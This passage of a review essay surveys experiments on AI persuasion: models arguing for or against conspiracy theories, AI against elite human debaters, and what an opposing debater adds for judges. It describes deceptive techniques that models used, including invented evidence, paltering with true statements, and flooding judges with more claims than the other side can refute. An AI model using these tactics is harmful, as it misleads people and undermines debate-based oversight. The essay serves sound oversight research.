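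Relying on prior belief can be rational. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point to a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which even an ideal reasoner would let prior belief affect how strong an argument seems. An implausible claim needs better evidence than a plausible one. But relying on a prior belief does harm when the belief is wrong, and a judge who holds a wrong belief can't tell that it is wrong.

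### One AI arguing for either side

Newer experiments replace the recorded message with a language model that answers each person individually. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether the truth has a persuasive advantage. They recruited 3,996 Americans over four studies. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, and they then chatted with a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

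The researchers told the models that they could invent evidence, except in the third study, where the model had to use accurate arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
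| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two studies found no detectable difference between the two directions. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people further towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini did the reverse. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote a theory and lowered belief by 14.0 points instead.

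Large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory convinced many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

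Requiring the model to use accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as it was without the restriction.

A model can mislead people with true claims. In the second study, the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The dishonest human debater in the Pashkov debate did the same with a genuine quotation. Checking each statement doesn't expose this kind of deception, because the speaker misleads by leaving out context. An opponent who knows that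 context has a reason to supply it, unlike a lone adviser.

The study also provides some evidence about who is easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI and, to a lesser extent, people with more education changed theirs less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. These results concern how much people's views changed, not whether those views became more accurate. People who are hard to persuade resist good corrections as well as lies, so resistance alone doesn't make someone a good judge.

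People's opinions of the AI didn't indicate whether it was honest either. In the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But an analysis of all four studies together found slightly higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories, so it isn't clear which kind of conversation people prefer.

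### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal, chatted by text, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

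| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, measured against people who had chatted about something else.

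The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When it had to write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before each reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (plausible range −1.7 to +1.6), so it was about as persuasive as a very good human debater.

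Speed and length mattered because they allowed the AI to make more claims. Without limits it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' feeling that their partner had lied (0.05).

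Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular person cares about, or people might take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. Petty and colleagues raised the last possibility about Chaiken's six arguments. Under all three explanations, making more claims would also help a liar persuade people.

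*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several explanations for why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, which seems to conflict with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues. But the shorter replies still contained about two-thirds as many claims. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 37 claims to 12 lowers persuasion by 4.2 points, then removing one-third of the claims should lower it by only about 1.5 points, which a study could easily miss.

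Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect was less durable than that of human persuaders. They might have expected it to be, because AI's messages were rapid and lengthy and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner.

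Debate experiments usually give both sides the same word limit, so neither side can win by writing more. But a judge can still get more claims than they can check. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims leave about 23 seconds for each. A dishonest debater can also exploit an equal limit, because refuting a claim often takes more words than making it. If the dishonest debater makes twelve claims and the honest one has room to refute three, nine remain unanswered.

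In theory, the honest debater needs to refute only one claim if the opponent's whole case depends on it. This works only if the judge treats that refutation as decisive instead of counting the claims that survive. None of the debate experiments has tested how human judges respond by varying the number of claims while holding length constant.

### What an opponent changes

Persuasion experiments and debate experiments differ in several ways at once.

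| | Typical persuasion experiment | Typical debate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | One | Two, who usually answer each other |
| Question | Often a matter of opinion | Has an answer key |
| Result | How far an attitude moves | Whether the verdict is correct |
| Audience | Students or online participants with no reward for being right | Often selected or trained judges, some with a reward for being right |
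| Factual claims | No checking during the conversation | Verified quotations in most hidden-text experiments |
| Length | Whatever the speaker writes | Usually the same limit for both sides |

Some of these differences limit what persuasion studies can show. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on political opinions can't measure a truth advantage, because there is no established correct answer to whether Britain should adopt a policy. The conspiracy experiments can measure one, because most of the theories were false.

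Debate judges also know that one speaker is defending a wrong answer, but that knowledge alone may not protect them much. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, although in those conversations the AI was arguing for the truth.

Accountability could matter more. In their last study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while hearing the case for it raised their private belief but had little effect on what they would share. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. A judge who must sign and defend a verdict might be more careful too, but writing a hypothetical post is very different from giving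 a verdict.

Persuasion research and debate experiments agree where their conditions overlap. A lone adviser can mislead people about as easily as inform them, and several consultancy experiments found something similar. When the material becomes too difficult, people turn to cues, as the mock jurors did with credentials. Evidence also accounts for most of the persuasion in both kinds of research. Models that argued without facts were much less persuasive, and judges of hidden-text debates relied mainly on the quotations.

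Two one-sided experiments are a poor guide to the result of a debate. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. If these effects simply added up, a debate would move the average person's belief by only 1.5 points and would be nearly useless. Yet debates about hidden stories made people much more accurate, and people in Carro and colleagues' study improved even without a hidden text.

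The comparison is rough. A verdict is a choice between two answers, so a small change in belief can decide it for a judge who starts near 50%. But hearing the two sides together probably has an effect that separate speeches can't.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments hint at what that might be. After a model had argued for a theory, a second model read the whole conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Adding the two separate effects would have left it 1.5 points above that level. In the last study, people also had a correction session after hearing the case against their theory, and it did not undo the good effect of the first conversation, so the second model was not merely reversing the effect of whatever people had just heard.

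This still falls well short of a debate. Before the second conversation, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the first model might have used false information, and the notice alone may have lowered their belief in it. The first model had no chance to answer. The second was always honest, whereas in a debate the critic may be the one lying.

Courts come closer to testing what an opponent adds, since lawyers cross-examine witnesses and each side can call its own expert. Cooper and colleagues left cross-examination out of their video, and neither of their experts answered the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws in scientific evidence only some of the time. Most of the hidden-text debates had more hopeful results, but jurors face harder material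 and have no software to mark which of the witnesses' statements are genuine. Hans, who studies juries, finds that jurors have particular trouble with research methods, statistics and probability estimates. Hans proposes letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, and giving them tutorials on the science before they have to judge it. These remedies address jurors' ability rather than their motivation.
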